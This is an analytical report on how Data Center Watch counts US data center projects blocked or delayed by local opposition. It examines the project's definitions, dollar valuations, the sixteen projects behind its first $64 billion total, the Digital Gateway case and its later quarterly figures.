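# How Data Center Watch counts blocked and delayed data center projects

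## What Data Center Watch is and the counting rules it has published

Data Center Watch is a research project that tracks local opposition to data centers in the United States. It belongs to 10a Labs, a company that does security and intelligence work for AI developers and technology firms. Since spring 2025, it has published reports on how many data center projects have been blocked or delayed amid local opposition. Each report includes a dollar total, which was $64 billion in the first report and about $130 billion for the first three months of 2026 alone. Magazines, campaign groups and engineering consultants have cited its work. How reliable the totals are depends on the counting rules, which Data Center Watch has published for free only once, in the first report.

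### Who runs it, and for whom

Miquel Vila is Data Center Watch's lead analyst, according to S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*, identifies him as a supply chain and political risk analyst at 10a Labs. The project's first report draws on research from May 2024 to March 2025. His team has since issued updates for the second quarter of 2025, the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and it also sends out a weekly newsletter. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 11/14/2025* (2025), which is typical of its output, announces the second-quarter report and then covers Archbald, Pennsylvania, where residents wanted the council to consider a zoning amendment they had drafted.

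Data Center Watch called itself both "a boutique research firm" and "a research project from 10a Labs" on a version of its home page that listed the second-half 2025 report as "coming soon". It described its research as "objective, fact-based, and nonpartisan". The same page offered free updates on "the political risks facing American data center projects", a phrase that someone advising a developer or an investor would use, rather than residents fighting a rezoning.

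The clearest statement about who funds Data Center Watch comes from an outside engineering consultancy, Exponent (2025), which wrote that 10a Labs does. 10a Labs' advertisement for a part-time researcher, *Data Center Watch Fellow*, lists the company's customers as frontier AI labs, "AI unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion), Fortune 10 companies and global technology platforms. When Jackson and Totoni (2026) wrote about that advertisement in *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents*, a representative told them that Data Center Watch has no recruiting function separate from 10a Labs, which means it is a project inside the company.

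So the parent company, 10a Labs, makes its money from an industry that needs data centers, and it also sells the detailed versions of the reports. In the advertisement, 10a Labs does not name its customers or say whether any of them pay for this research. The incentives are mixed, because a seller of risk analysis gains when the risk looks large, while a developer might prefer that it look manageable. This is not evidence that anyone has skewed the numbers, but it is a good reason to want the counting rules in writing.

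### How a data center wins local approval

A developer files an application with a county or city. If the zoning does not already permit a data center, the developer asks for a rezoning or a conditional use permit, which allows a particular use and is decided case by case. A planning commission holds a hearing and votes, though its vote is often only advisory. An elected council or board of supervisors then decides. Opponents can sue afterwards.

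Some places allow data centers "by right", meaning without a discretionary vote on each project. Exponent notes that Loudoun County, Virginia, recently ended this practice. The AI Now Institute urges local governments to create a separate conditional use permit for data centers so they can reject applications that conflict with local water or energy plans. Power supply and water need separate approvals. MediaJustice (2025), a campaign group, tells organisers to treat each of these decisions as a chance to slow or stop a project.

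An early refusal is therefore often not final. In Santa Clara, California, the planning commission refused a conditional use permit in March 2024, but the city council approved the project that August. In Fort Worth, Texas, the zoning commission narrowly voted against a campus in July 2024, but the council approved the zoning two months later. The developer still needed approval for its site plan. Anyone counting stopped projects has to decide how to count cases like these.

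### Where the first report looked

For *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, Data Center Watch selected the 28 states where a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company, here Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft) had a data center of more than 50 megawatts in planning or development. It searched local media, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements in those states, and built a database of activist activity and the officials involved. It found 142 activist groups in 24 of the states and listed none in the other four. It also logged more than 23 online petitions, with over 31,000 signatures since 2022, as a rough second measure of opposition.

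Data Center Watch uses the 50-megawatt threshold to select states, not individual projects. It says that it follows "large-scale" projects but sets no minimum size for them, and the developer need not be a hyperscaler. The list excluded contested projects in the other 22 states, although the researchers present their work as the first comprehensive mapping "across the country". By March 2026 they were counting groups in 49 states. Either hyperscalers had spread to more states or the researchers had widened their search, and the free summaries do not show which.

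Zoning records, such as rezoning applications, planning staff reports and the minutes of votes, would fall under "government filings". In the PDF edition, Data Center Watch links its claims to sources. For the six blocked projects, those links lead to newspapers, trade and local news sites, a public broadcaster, Facebook and the website of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group. None leads to a planning department's own files. The entry for the Digital Gateway, a $24.7 billion campus in Virginia, does cite a Prince William County planning document.

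Newspapers are a good source for the result of a vote but a weaker one for whether an application is still active six months later, and they would not record a withdrawal that no reporter covered. Even well-reported cases can be missing. Inside Climate News' *Report Highlights Community Pushback Stalling $64 Billion in Data Center Development Nationwide* describes one in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, where supervisors rejected a rezoning after a community campaign, effectively ending a data center project that the first report did not feature. The article does not give the date of the vote, which would fall outside the research period if it took place after March 2025.

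Exponent adds that the researchers compiled the report using large language models and human analysts. The published method does not cover this, so readers cannot tell whether the models only searched for articles or also decided how to label each project. The fellowship advertisement describes the human work as research in "social media, forums, and news outlets" for up to 20 hours a week, with some help in refining the methods.

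### Who counts as opposition

Data Center Watch counts a wide range of efforts to obstruct data centers or the infrastructure that supplies them with energy, such as transmission lines. These include campaigns for restrictive zoning and for regulations, oversight or taxes aimed at data centers that would raise their costs. It also counts groups working on related issues that could hinder data centers indirectly, and gives opposition to new power plants as an example. A group that fights a gas plant could therefore be on the list even if it has never taken a position on a data center.

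That definition doesn't fit well with the report's summary, which describes all 142 groups as "organizing to block data center construction and expansion". A group that wants data centers to pay more for electricity may be content to see them built. Further down, the researchers describe the same 142 groups as trying to block data centers or to increase the regulatory burden on them, which does fit the definition.

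Data Center Watch classifies the groups as grassroots groups or formal organisations. Grassroots groups have no legal structure. They usually form around one proposed project and work through social media, petitions, letters and comments at public meetings. Formal organisations often have staff and the money to go to court. The most common are local chapters of national bodies such as the Sierra Club or Clean Water Action, but the category also includes established civic groups, such as Friends of the Columbia Gorge in Oregon, and organisations set up specifically to oppose data centers. Data Center Watch sets no minimum membership for either kind and has no rule for dropping a group once its fight is over.

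Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, quotes the first-quarter 2026 report as saying that in some places "the mere rumor of a data center" set off organised resistance before anyone had filed plans.

The first report counts 42 groups in Virginia, about three in ten of the national total. It also describes the Data Center Reform Coalition, which coordinates 41 organisations in the north of the state. The definition does not specify whether a coalition counts once or whether its members count too. The coalition and its 41 members add up to exactly 42, which suggests that all of them were counted, but that would leave no room for any Virginia group outside the coalition. If the coalition was counted once on behalf of all its members, the 42 entries would represent more than 80 organisations. The text does not list the groups by name, so neither reading can be confirmed. The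 founders that Inside Climate News names include the Coalition to Protect Prince William County, the Piedmont Environmental Council and the Sierra Club, each of which would meet the definition on its own.

### "Blocked" and "delayed"

Data Center Watch counts a project as *blocked* when its development has definitively halted, either because local authorities denied the permits or because the developer voluntarily withdrew the proposal in response to local opposition.

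Data Center Watch counts a project as *delayed* when something has disrupted its original timeline but the developer is still trying to get permits and regulatory approval. The listed causes are a prolonged regulatory review, a temporary permit denial, a legal challenge, or local opposition strong enough to make the developer change or postpone its plans.

Read literally, the definitions of "blocked" and "delayed" do not always require opposition. The phrase about local opposition applies to withdrawals and not to permit denials, so a project would count as blocked if a county refused it a permit over flood risk, even if nobody had protested. A project held up by a slow environmental review would count as delayed. The report's stated focus on challenges "primarily driven by organized activist groups" presumably excludes such cases, but the researchers do not explain how they apply that filter.

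Two special rules deal with projects that come back:

- If a developer revives a blocked project, it becomes delayed, on the reasoning that activists disrupted the original timeline.
- If a company withdraws a project and then proposes a similar one at a different site nearby, the new proposal counts as a distinct project.

Neither rule lowers the headline total when a project comes back. Under the first, the project's value moves from the blocked column to the delayed column, and the total is the sum of the two. Under the second, the withdrawn project remains blocked at full value even if the company later builds a similar one nearby. The largest blocked project in the first report is such a case. Tract withdrew a $14 billion plan in Arizona in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the same area that August. If residents had then delayed the replacement too, nearly the same planned investment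 could have entered the total twice.

Both rules are defensible if the aim is to record disruption, since the project left the first site and the developer lost time. But the rules are a poor measure of investment lost to the country, or even to the county. The second rule also depends on the words "similar" and "nearby", and Data Center Watch does not say how similar or how near the second proposal must be. Exponent misread this rule to mean that several large blocked projects had faced no local opposition and were simply resubmissions. The rule only determines how to count the second proposal, and in Tract's case residents had pressed the authorities to refuse the rezoning before the company withdrew.

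### What the written rules leave open

Data Center Watch sets no minimum length for a delay. It labels both the Santa Clara project and the Digital Gateway as delayed. When the first report came out, the Santa Clara project was five months behind schedule, while the Digital Gateway faced at least three lawsuits and its delay had no foreseeable end.

There is also no rule for when a delayed project leaves the list. The definition describes the developer as "still working" to get approval, which suggests that a project should leave once it is approved, yet Santa Clara's council had approved that project seven months before the March 2025 cut-off. There is also no rule for when a project that has sat idle for years becomes blocked.

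Data Center Watch states no rule for assigning dollar values to projects, and warns only that some figures are estimates and may change. Without a rule, it has treated land prices inconsistently. For the Santa Clara project, it entered the $79 million the developer paid for the property. For an Amazon project in Warrenton, Virginia, it entered the investment as undisclosed, although the researchers knew the land had cost $39 million.

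Fourth, the researchers publish no criteria for judging whether opposition caused a project's outcome. They caution that opposition is seldom the whole explanation and that each project needs its own assessment.

Later publications fill in few of these gaps. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* comes closest to a rule on value. It puts the 2025 total at $156 billion or more for projects "with publicly disclosed values", so projects without a public price add nothing to the sum. It does not specify which figure to use when a developer and a county official give different ones, or when a company has announced both a first phase and a full build-out. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* reports that 66% of the protested projects it tracked that quarter were blocked or delayed, which matches its counts of 20 disrupted projects and 30 that groups had targeted. The researchers therefore also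 track contested projects that are not disrupted. They give no comparable rate for projects that nobody protested, so the 66% cannot show what the protests changed.

Neither those free summaries nor Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* restates the definitions of "blocked" and "delayed". Vila's interviews don't supply the missing rules either. He talked to Rogelberg about the growing size of advocacy groups and the likelihood of more court fights, and to S&P Global about where opposition was rising. Reports of the figures also use different labels. Lichtenberg describes projects as "blocked or stalled", and Rogelberg describes them as "delayed or cancelled", although a project that Data Center Watch calls blocked may still return. The rules might be in the detailed reports that Data Center Watch sells, but it advertises those as containing full project-level data, case studies and political analysis,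 and doesn't mention definitions.

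## The sixteen projects behind the $64 billion total

Data Center Watch has no written rule for assigning dollar values, but its first report shows what it did in practice by listing all 16 projects behind the total, six blocked and ten delayed. The values and labels below are Data Center Watch's own, and the last column summarizes its account of where each project stood in March 2025.

| Project | Developer | Value | Label | Position in March 2025 |
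|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona | Tract | $14 billion | Blocked | Withdrawn; similar project announced nearby |
| Peculiar, Missouri | Diode Ventures | $1.5 billion | Blocked | City took data centers out of its zoning code |
| Chesterton, Indiana | Provident Realty Advisors | $1.3 billion | Blocked | Withdrawn |
| Henrico County, Virginia | DC Blox | $500 million | Blocked | Withdrawn; smaller version planned on the same site |
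| Catlett Station, Virginia | Headwaters Site Development | $400 million | Blocked | Withdrawn before a hearing |
| Cascade Locks, Oregon | Roundhouse Digital Infrastructure | $100 million | Blocked | Port authority dropped it after a recall election |
| Digital Gateway, Prince William County, Virginia | QTS and Compass | $24.7 billion | Delayed | Approved; in court |
| Culpeper County, Virginia | Culpeper Acquisitions | $12 billion | Delayed | Inactive; county board undecided |
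| King George County, Virginia | Amazon | $6 billion | Delayed | Approved in 2023; new board reopening the terms |
| Powhatan County, Virginia | Province Group | $3 billion | Delayed | Approved October 2024 |
| Fort Worth, Texas | WUSF 5 Rock Creek East | $750 million | Delayed | Zoning approved; site plan outstanding |
| Plaza 500, Fairfax County, Virginia | Starwood Capital | $165 million | Delayed | Initial approval; awaiting a power line decision |
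| Santa Clara, California | GI Partners | $79 million | Delayed | Approved August 2024 |
| Warrenton, Virginia | Amazon | Undisclosed | Delayed | Court-ordered pause of at least a year |
| Burns Harbor, Indiana | Provident Realty Advisors | Undisclosed | Delayed | Petition withdrawn for changes |
| Manassas, Virginia | Amazon | Undisclosed | Delayed | Board hearing postponed twice |

The six blocked projects total $17.8 billion, and the seven delayed projects with a stated value total $46.7 billion, for a combined $64.5 billion. Data Center Watch published the two parts as $18 billion and $46 billion. The delayed part would normally round to $47 billion, so the researchers presumably rounded it down to make the parts add up to $64 billion.

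The Digital Gateway, Tract's plan in Arizona and the Culpeper County plan account for $50.7 billion, or 79% of the total, so the total depends heavily on the values assigned to those three projects. The median project with a stated value was worth $1.3 billion. Nine of the 16 projects are in Virginia, and those nine plus Tract's make up 94% of the total. The projects in the other five states come to $3.7 billion.

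### Where the values come from

Most of the values appear to be what a developer or an official said the whole campus would cost once finished, whether or not anyone had committed the money.

The $24.7 billion figure for the Digital Gateway came from the county. Data Center Frontier's *Rezoning for PW Digital Gateway Data Centers Approved*, a trade publication's account of the December 2023 vote, attributes it to county finance officials, as an estimate of "potential investment". The estimate seems to be older than the vote, since Data Center Watch links its entry to a county planning file with the date February 25, 2022 in its name. Staff were also pricing a different project then from the one the county later approved. In November 2022, when supervisors changed the county's long-term land use plan to allow the campus, Data Center Frontier's *PW Digital Gateway Advances as Prince William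 Supervisors Back Massive Project* put the staff figure at nearly $25 billion, for a corridor with room for up to 27 million square feet of data centers. Developers had proposed 18 million square feet at that point, and the county approved about 23 million a year later. If staff had priced the full 27 million, the same rate would give about $21 billion for the approved campus.

The money would also have arrived slowly. LSI Communications' *Benefits Analysis of PW Digital Gateway* (2022), a paper supporting the project, spreads the staff estimate over 20 years. A supporter's opinion piece in Potomac Local, *PW Digital Gateway will lower tax burden on homeowners, fund schools* (2022), gives a breakdown from the county analysis, with just over $4 billion coming in the first five years. By March 2025, only 15 months had passed since the rezoning, so any construction the lawsuits had held up was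 a small part of the $24.7 billion.

Other people put very different prices on the same campus. Ann Wheeler, who chaired the county board, spoke of $40 billion at the 2023 hearing. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026), which summarises a magazine's history of the project, gives a projection of $5 billion to $20 billion. Using $5 billion instead of $24.7 billion would lower the $64 billion total to about $45 billion, and using $40 billion would raise it to about $80 billion. Data Center Watch reasonably chose a documented official estimate from the middle of that range, but the total is much less precise than it looks because this one entry can change it by $35 billion.

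County staff may have known how rough their forecast of $400 million a year in tax revenue was. The forecast came from the same staff analysis as the investment figure. Bristow Beat's *Financial Study Predicts Prince William Digital Gateway Won't Provide Positive Tax Revenue* describes a critical study by John Lyver, a NASA scientist who lives near the site and opposes the project. According to Lyver, the county's deputy finance director called it an "exercise in futility" to look for a more precise revenue number.

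Tract's $14 billion has a different weakness, because Tract's future customers would presumably have spent most of the money. ABC15's *$14 billion West Valley data center project request withdrawn* describes Tract as a land acquisition firm. Tract assembles large sites with zoning and power for cloud companies and data center operators. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Tract breaks ground on 810MW data center park in Reno, Nevada*, Tract planned to start work in Arizona in 2025 and continue for 15 to 18 years. Spread evenly over that period, $14 billion is less than $1 billion a year.

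The $12 billion Culpeper figure, almost a fifth of the $64 billion total, is the hardest to trace. Data Center Watch does not attribute it to anyone. The entry's two links are on other sentences, one about who might use the site (perhaps Google or Meta) and one about the developer asking for a deferral. The figure is also high for a 426-acre site. It works out at $28 million per acre, compared with about $14 million for Tract's withdrawn plan and $12 million for the Digital Gateway. Taller or more tightly packed buildings could explain the difference.

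The values are more reassuring when divided by electrical capacity. DC Blox's project and Powhatan's each come to $10 million per megawatt. For the Digital Gateway, Data Center Frontier cites a Washington Post report that Compass wanted up to 1.7 gigawatts and QTS about 60% of that, which puts the campus at roughly $9 million per megawatt. The similar results suggest that at least these three values are for sites built out to their full planned power.

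Two omissions lower the total slightly. The Santa Clara project is counted at its $79 million land price, without the four-storey data center that GI Partners wanted to build, and three projects with undisclosed investment are counted as zero. One of these, Amazon's 220,000-square-foot Warrenton data center, would be worth about $500 million at the price per square foot of the Powhatan and DC Blox projects. Even if all three matched the list's median of $1.3 billion, they would add only about 6% to the total. These omissions are small compared with the uncertainty about the Digital Gateway alone.

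### Withdrawals and returns

Data Center Watch's definition of "blocked" lists permit denials first, but none of the six blocked entries describes a local government simply refusing a permit. In Peculiar, the city removed data centers from its zoning ordinance after residents organised against the plan. In Cascade Locks, voters recalled two port officials who had supported the project, and the port authority then dropped it. Developers withdrew the other four projects, which are worth $16.2 billion, or 91% of the blocked total, so how much was lost depends mostly on what those developers did next.

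In November 2023, Tract applied to rezone about 1,000 acres for as many as 30 buildings with 5.6 million square feet of space. It asked to withdraw the application in a letter dated April 18, 2024. (Data Center Watch gives the date as May, probably because the newspaper story it links to appeared on May 2.) By August, Tract had a plan for a nearby site. AZBEX's *Tract planning 1,700-acre Buckeye data center campus* reports that an earlier plan for nearly 10,000 homes there never went ahead. At the end of that month, Tract (2024) announced that it had bought 2,069 acres at the site and expected up to 20 million square feet of data centers, more than three times the floor area of the withdrawn plan. CommercialSearch's *Tract Eyes Massive Data Center Campus Near Phoenix* put the price of the new campus at $14 billion too.

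Without Tract's withdrawn plan, the blocked total falls from $17.8 billion to $3.8 billion. That project moved across town and grew, so most of the "$18 billion blocked" is not investment that Arizona and five other places lost.

Tract said, however, that the purchase followed 24 months of work with the city, the state and the seller's representative, so it must have started on the second site in about August 2022, more than a year before it applied to rezone the first. Perhaps the company wanted both campuses, in which case the area did lose one because of the opposition. Or it may have had two candidate sites and kept the one the city preferred. ABC15 reports that, besides residents, staff in both Goodyear and Buckeye objected, because the plan was incompatible with the first site's designated land uses.

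In November 2024, DC Blox withdrew its plan for a 195,000-square-foot project in Henrico County. In February 2025, it announced a single-storey data center of 65,000 square feet on the same property, farther from houses and on a part that needed no rezoning. Under Data Center Watch's rules, a revived project should move from blocked to delayed, but this one is still listed as blocked, at the full $500 million. The researchers may have seen the smaller building as a new project, although their rule for new projects covers proposals at a different location. Either label gives the same headline total, but a measure of lost investment would have to subtract the value of the smaller building, which DC Blox still hoped to build.

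Data Center Watch handled Plaza 500 in Fairfax County more consistently. The county's planning commission deferred the project indefinitely in November 2022, Starwood filed again in February 2024, and Data Center Watch lists it as delayed.

The distinction between blocked and delayed is less clear for Provident's two Indiana projects. The company withdrew from Chesterton in June 2024 and from neighbouring Burns Harbor that October, both times after residents had protested. Data Center Watch labels Chesterton blocked and Burns Harbor delayed, presumably because Provident said it would modify the Burns Harbor plan and address residents' concerns, although it had submitted nothing new five months later. Burns Harbor also looks like a second attempt at the Chesterton project, so the list may include both a withdrawn project and its replacement. Including Burns Harbor added one to the number of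 projects but did not raise the dollar total, because Provident never disclosed a value for it.

### Delays short and long

Three of the ten delayed projects, in Fort Worth, Santa Clara and Powhatan, had already won the vote that opponents were trying to stop. In Powhatan, the planning commission deferred its decision in July 2024, and the county approved the project that October by three votes to two. Together, the three projects add $3.8 billion to the total.

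Fort Worth has the best claim to remain on the list, because its site plan was still outstanding and the developer also had to answer questions about city water rules. The argument for calling the Powhatan project delayed is mostly about what could happen later. The utility, Dominion Energy, would have to build a substation and power lines, which could give opponents another chance, and activists "remain vigilant". Those are good reasons for an investor to keep watching the project, but weak reasons to count $3 billion as delayed five months after the county approved it.

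The Culpeper and King George projects, worth $18 billion together, were in real doubt. Culpeper's planning commission voted unanimously against the rezoning in June 2024. The developer then asked the county board to postpone its decision, and by March 2025 the project was inactive. A reader could fairly call it effectively blocked. Amazon had a stronger formal position in King George, because the county had approved its project in December 2023 and signed an agreement with it. But a newly elected board voted to renegotiate, and in April 2024 it moved to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land, aiming to make it agricultural again. The dispute was partly about better terms for the county, such as infrastructure and wider buffers, so the project could still have gone ahead.

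Data Center Watch counts the full price of each delayed project, however short the delay. Measuring what the delays cost would require knowing how long they lasted and how much spending was planned for those months. By the county's figures, about $4 billion would be spent on the Digital Gateway in the first five years, so a one-year delay would postpone roughly $800 million on average.

Data Center Watch gives its research timeline as May 2024 to March 2025, but Cascade Locks lost its data center in July 2023, and Santa Clara's commission voted in March 2024. The timeline may describe when the researchers worked. The report also refers to projects blocked or delayed "over the last two years", which would cover both cases. The $64 billion is therefore closer to a two-year total than a ten-month one, and dividing it by ten months would make the early pace of opposition look more than twice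 as fast as it was.

### How the largest project ended

The Digital Gateway, the largest of the delayed projects, later failed. Classifying it as delayed was reasonable in March 2025, because the developers had their rezonings and a judge had dismissed one of the lawsuits the previous October. Opponents lost again in July 2025, when the Virginia Court of Appeals ruled against residents in a separate case.

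Virginia courts blocked the Prince William Digital Gateway because the county had not properly advertised the rezoning. The county had to advertise the proposal twice, at least six days apart, before rezoning the land. Andrews (2026), in *Virginia Appeals Court upholds block on Prince William Digital Gateway project*, explains that the first notice never ran because the county had failed to confirm it with the newspaper. The county published later notices and held the hearing anyway. Twelve residents sued, and in August 2025 Judge Kimberly Irving ruled the rezonings void. The Court of Appeals upheld that decision on March 31, 2026.

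The project's defenders then dropped out one at a time. The county board voted on April 15 to stop defending the rezonings in court, according to Bisnow's *Developer Abandons Massive Virginia Data Center Plan After Court Ruling*. Juriga and Ray (2026) report in *Construction of data centers booms, as does opposition* that officials said the county had by then spent more than $1.7 million on the lawsuits. Compass dropped out later in April. QTS withdrew its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court and terminated the project on July 2, according to InsideNoVa's *Digital Gateway data center project dies after final developer withdraws appeal*.

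This one change to Data Center Watch's 2025 list would raise the blocked total from $17.8 billion to $42.5 billion and lower the delayed total to $22 billion, leaving the headline total at $64.5 billion. Tract's case makes the blocked total look too high, but this case shows that it could also be far too low, because delayed projects can still fail.

The definition of "blocked" does not mention court rulings, so the case would have to qualify as a withdrawal in response to local opposition. QTS gave no such reason in the notice that InsideNoVa quotes, but Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026) mentions years of local opposition and litigation. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, said public opposition "was ultimately what killed the project", according to All Virginia News's summary of a magazine article.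 She explained that voters had removed the supervisors who backed the project and that the new board would not have approved it again. With a supportive board, the county could have advertised the hearing properly and held a second vote, since the appeals court had left the underlying change to the land use plan in place.

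## The quarterly totals since 2025 and what can be checked

Readers could follow the Digital Gateway to its end because Data Center Watch had named the project and given its dollar value. Data Center Watch has not published a free project list since. For the periods after March 2025, the public has totals, a few percentages and a count of opposition groups.

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Groups listed at end of period | Average per project |
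|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 | $4.0 billion |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 | $4.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | 396 | $3.3 billion |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 | $1.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 | $1.5 billion |

Most of these figures come from Data Center Watch's own summaries. The count of 48 projects for 2025 comes from Egan (2026), in *Data Center Opposition Growing Across States*, and the latest quarter's figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch released its report on that quarter, apparently its most recent, in September 2026, almost three months after the quarter ended. On the same schedule, a third-quarter report would come out in December.

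### More projects, less money in each

Data Center Watch called the second quarter of 2025 a "turning point", then used the same phrase for the second half of the year, when the dollar total was much lower. Subtracting the second quarter from the annual figures leaves at most 28 projects and $58 billion for July to December, or about $29 billion a quarter.

The number and total value of blocked and delayed projects both reached records in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, the number of projects fell by 40% and their value fell by almost half, to $68 billion. That was about 30% less than in the second quarter of 2025, although more than twice as many projects were involved.

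The average value per project has fallen by more than two-thirds since the second quarter of 2025. A wider search that brought in smaller projects would lower the average, as would a larger share of projects without a public price. If 15 of the latest 45 projects had no public price, the other 30 would average $2.3 billion, compared with $1.5 billion across all 45.

A few very large projects may also have raised the early average. Calma (2025), in *Communities are rising up against data centers*, reports that Applied Digital paused a $16 billion campus in South Dakota after state lawmakers rejected a bill offering sales tax refunds. Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition*, the free summary for the second quarter of 2025, mentions a major South Dakota project suspended amid disputes over tax breaks. If this is the same project, it made up about a sixth of that quarter's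 $98 billion. The other 19 projects would still average $4.3 billion without it, so it explains little of the later fall in the average.

The case also does not clearly fit the written definition of "delayed". The causes listed in the first report all concern permits, lawsuits or local opposition, and do not include a legislature's refusal of a tax refund. Either the researchers interpret those causes broadly or they have since added to the list.

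Opponents could become more effective while the totals fall, so the lower total for mid-2026 doesn't necessarily mean that opposition had weakened. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes local governments that restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new construction for 18 months on June 30. In August, Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium that runs through 2031, without a specific project in mind. A developer who stays away from such a county never files a plan, so there is no project to count and no price to add to the total.

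### How much of the money was blocked

Calma gives the only breakdown of blocked and delayed dollars for any period after the first report. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition blocked $24.2 billion of projects and delayed $73.7 billion. The delayed share was about 75%, close to the 72% in the first report.

According to Vila's figures in Egan's article, 31 projects were cancelled and 17 delayed in the whole of 2025. By number, almost two-thirds were blocked, but the delayed projects may be much larger. In the first report, delayed projects with a stated value averaged $6.7 billion and blocked ones $3 billion. Some projects that were delayed in June may also have been cancelled by December. Neither explanation can be tested without a dollar split for 2025, and the free material for 2026 doesn't separate blocked from delayed projects by number or dollar value.

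### Figures that do not agree

*Data center opposition has consolidated*, Data Center Watch's summary for late 2025, gives the year's total as $152 billion in one paragraph and "at least $156 billion" in another. The larger figure is attributed to moratoria and litigation as well as local opposition, so the extra $4 billion might be projects that only those two added causes affected. Someone might equally have updated one figure and not the other. The gap is under 3%, which is small compared with the $35 billion range of published prices for the Digital Gateway alone.

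The "125% surge" in the headline for the second quarter of 2025 is harder to account for, because Data Center Watch does not say publicly what rose. The number of listed groups rose by 32%, from 142 to 188, and the dollar value was 53% higher than in the first report. The 20 disrupted projects are 125% of the first report's 16, but that is an increase of 25%. The match may be a coincidence, and the paid report may contain a measure that did rise by 125%. The first report's 16 projects were spread over more than two years, so the rise in the number of projects per quarter would be far larger than 125%.

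The comparison between early 2026 and the year before is also loose. The first quarter had 56% more projects than all of 2025, but their total value was 17% lower. Data Center Watch described the quarter as "roughly matching the scale of all of 2025". Rogelberg's headline, that setbacks had "already exceeded last year's", is correct for the number of projects but not for their value. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* gives the quarter's value as "the same amount that was blocked throughout 2025", which ignores a $26 billion difference and counts every delayed project as blocked.

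### The 66% success rate

The closest figure to a success rate for opponents is the 66% from the second quarter of 2025, or 20 of the 30 projects that local groups had targeted. Fortune (2026) didn't mention that the figure covered only targeted projects, and reported that the 20 proposals, in 11 states, were two-thirds of the projects Data Center Watch was tracking. A reader could easily conclude that two-thirds of all planned data centers in the country were being blocked or delayed.

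Even as a rate for contested projects, 66% could be too high or too low. Small protests that fail at their first hearing may never reach a newspaper, and leaving them out makes opponents look more successful than they are. The rate could be too low because the period was only about three months long, and the ten projects still on schedule in June could have been blocked or delayed later. The 66% also counts delays that end in approval as successes, like the one in Powhatan.

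The equivalent figure for the second quarter of 2026 has a different denominator. According to TechSpot, the 45 affected projects made up more than half of the large-scale developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that quarter. If all 45 belong to that group, it contains fewer than 90 projects.

The change from two-thirds to "more than half" does not show a decline, because the earlier rate covers protested projects and the later one covers newly tracked projects. The meaning of the later rate depends on how Data Center Watch chooses which projects to track, which the public material does not make clear. If it adds every large proposal it can find, then most new large projects in the country met serious trouble within about three months, which would be remarkable. If it mostly adds projects after a dispute has reached the news, a rate above half would be expected.

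### Adding the quarters together

The two quarters of 2026 sum to 120 projects and $198 billion, and both totals are being repeated. BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled* summarizes a Guardian opinion piece by Adam McKay, a film director, and Philip Eubanks, who heads the Climate Emergency Fund and wants donors to support local groups. The summary puts the number of obstructed or postponed developments at 120 or more "across 49 states". But 49 is the number of states where Data Center Watch lists opposition groups, and it has not said in its free summaries how many states had disrupted projects. Data Center Watch included a press headline beginning "Nearly $200 Billion Worth of Data Center Projects" in its September newsletter, without comment.

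The sum of the quarterly totals is valid only if Data Center Watch counts a project once when its delay spans more than one quarter. Suppose a $10 billion project goes to court in February 2026 and is still there in June. If Data Center Watch reports everything disrupted during a quarter, the project belongs in both the first- and second-quarter totals, and adding them counts its $10 billion twice. If it reports only new disruptions, the project appears only in the first quarter, and the sum is correct.

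Data Center Watch has not published a rule on whether a project counted in one quarter can be counted again in the next. If all 45 projects from the second quarter were already among the 75 from the first, the half-year total would be 75 projects worth $130 billion. With no overlap, it would be 120 projects worth $198 billion, so the actual total is somewhere in that range.

Two pieces of indirect evidence favour the upper end. First, TechSpot's wording, taken literally, means that Data Center Watch began tracking all 45 projects in the second quarter, so none could have been in the first quarter's total. But this is a journalist's paraphrase, and it may compare two sets of projects that only partly overlap. Second, Egan reports yearly counts of one project for 2023, 15 for 2024 and 48 for 2025. The first two add up to the 16 projects in the first report, so the researchers seem to have assigned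 each of those projects to a single year, even if its dispute lasted longer.

It is still unclear how the researchers count a delayed project that is later canceled. The Digital Gateway's court defeats in August 2025 and March 2026 and Compass's departure in April 2026 fell in three different reporting periods, and each could have justified a new entry. The project's full $24.7 billion would be about 43% of the $58 billion left for the second half of 2025, 19% of the total for early 2026, or 36% of the total for the second quarter. If the researchers never entered it again, the later totals avoid double counting but leave out the largest known cancellation. Knowing which periods included the Digital Gateway would be enough to work out most of the rule.

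### Why the list of groups grew

Data Center Watch searched only 28 states for its first report. It listed groups in 42 states by the end of 2025, in 49 by March 2026, and in every state except Hawaii in the following quarter. Some of the growth from 142 groups to 843 must come from searching in more places.

A rough calculation suggests that adding states explains the smaller part of the increase. The first report found about six groups for each state that had any. At that rate, 49 states would have about 290 groups, which is about 150 more than the first report found and well short of the 700 actually added. The true share is probably lower still, because the first search covered the states with the largest planned projects, where opposition was presumably strongest. The rest of the increase came from more groups per state, about 17 by mid-2026.

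Part of that increase is surely real, because developers were proposing more data centers. Calma calls this a big reason opposition grew and cites a 43% rise in capacity over a year in the four largest North American markets. Vila told S&P Global that opposition was likely to grow as long as the industry kept expanding. The groups' locations also changed. Virginia had three in ten of them in the first report, but by early 2026 Maryland, Ohio and Texas had the most, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*.

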